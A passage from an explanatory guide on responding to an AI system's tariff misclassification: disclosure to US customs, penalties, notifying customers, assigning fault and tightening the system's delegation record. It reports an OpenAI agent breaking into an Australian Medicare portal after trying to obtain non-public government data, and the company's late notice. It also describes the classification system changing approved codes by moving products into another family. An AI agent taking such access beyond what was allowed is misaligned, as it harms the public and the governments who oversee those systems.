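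But a hasty disclosure can be too narrow. If Marsh reported only the controllers, and CBP then found valves with the same fault while checking her account, her disclosure would not protect the valves. She should first search by software version, which takes a day or two, and ask a customs lawyer to read the draft. For an error that affected thousands of lines, the importer could estimate the lost duty from a statistical sample if CBP approves the method.

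Even if CBP had only a 10% chance of noticing the missing $36,000, the expected penalty could be as much as $7,200, perhaps more than the lawyer's fee. In its sworn declaration on entry, the importer also promises to hand over at once any information showing that its statements were wrong. Employees who knew of the error and kept filing the same code would risk a finding of fraud, for which the penalty can equal the full lost duty even after a disclosure.

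The exception for clerical errors probably doesn't cover a code that a model picked wrongly. Under the guidelines, even true clerical errors may indicate negligence if they are repeated over a long period or in many entries.

If CBP rejects the disclosure, correcting the error quickly may still reduce the penalty. Under the guidelines, it counts in an importer's favour to pay the missing duty promptly, or to prove that it corrected its procedures as soon as it learned of the violation. Unusual cooperation also counts, such as paying for special computer reports to help CBP's auditors.

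### Telling customers, and OpenAI's late notice to Australia

Customers who relied on the wrong code need to know it was wrong. Suppose the importer had built some of the controllers into pumps and certified to a Mexican buyer that the pumps were North American under the USMCA trade agreement. Whether a pump qualifies can depend on the tariff codes of its foreign parts, so the certificate might be wrong. US law imposes no penalty for a wrong certificate if the exporter promptly and voluntarily gives written notice to everyone who received it. Other customers may have copied the code into their customs declarations or paid a price that included the wrong duty.

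OpenAI waited too long to give this kind of notice after its agent broke into the Australian portal. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline using documents released to parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told the government 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September.

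OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. That made the delay more serious, because the government could not protect itself from a fault it did not know about. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

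A first notice can be short, though the concern about facts was reasonable because first accounts are often wrong. The importer could write to customers on 14 April that controllers shipped since 1 March may have the wrong tariff code, that customers should stop using that code, and that the correct one will follow within a week. It should write to a named person at each company and ask for a reply, because an email may go unread.

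CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australian law left such notices to the company's discretion when OpenAI sent its email. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and promised mandatory reporting in a bill planned for 2027. The review recommended only that the government "consider" a reporting duty with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The importer's duties to its customers likewise come mostly from its contracts, so it should set its own deadline for notifying them before an error occurs.

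### Who failed at what

Helen Marsh answers for the 60 wrong codes because she owns the decision. To find out what to change, the company has to look at what each person knew and did.

The vendor shortened the descriptions, but its update notice mentioned only "faster processing". The importer can claim its costs from the vendor as far as the contract allows.

The trade systems manager tested the update on 30 products, as the company's procedure required, and all 30 passed. None had a description longer than 40 characters. He and Marsh had chosen the products together, and neither had thought about length.

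The random sample had already included two of the controllers in March. A specialist approved both within 15 seconds, without opening the drawings. The auditor checks the queue for that day and finds that she had 75 lines to review while a colleague was ill. At ten minutes each, they would have taken twelve and a half hours, so her workload explains the quick approvals better than carelessness does. She should have reported that she could not do the work. But Marsh had set a limit of 40 reviews a day without having the queue software enforce it, so most of the fault is Marsh's.

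The most costly mistake was in the delegation record. Under the record, the system was not allowed to change an approved code, and everyone assumed that the software prevented this, but the system could still change a product's code by moving the product into another family. The specialists had also checked the code for pump parts about 16 times since the update, once for every $500,000 of goods. Each time the code was right for pump parts, but nobody had to check whether every line in the family was a pump part.

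### Changing the delegation record

| Item | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| The system may not | Change an approved code | The same, and the filing software now blocks any line whose code differs from the approved code for its part number |
| Software version | Tested on 30 products | Tested on 200 products, two from each family, including the longest descriptions |
| Check at $500,000 | The family's code | The code, and whether ten recent lines belong in the family |
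| Early end | The vendor changes the model | The vendor changes any part of the system |
| Reviews | A decision within one working day | The same, with at most 40 reviews a day for each specialist, enforced by the queue software |
| After withdrawal | The system only drafts | The broker also holds unfiled lines, and the owner notifies affected customers within two working days |

The first change would have stopped the error at the first controller, because the filing software would have compared two codes and found that they differed. This comparison needs no AI and costs almost nothing to run. But it works only when an invoice includes a part number, so the importer still needs the random sample for invoices without one. The larger check at $500,000 takes longer. At two minutes a line, looking at ten lines adds more than three hours a month for pump parts alone.

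Marsh may restore the system's authority once she has recorded her reason. Before she restores it, the trade systems manager can run the vendor's repaired version on all 13,800 lines from the six weeks and compare the results with the corrected entries. If the repaired version still classifies any controller as a pump part, specialists continue to approve the codes the system drafts.
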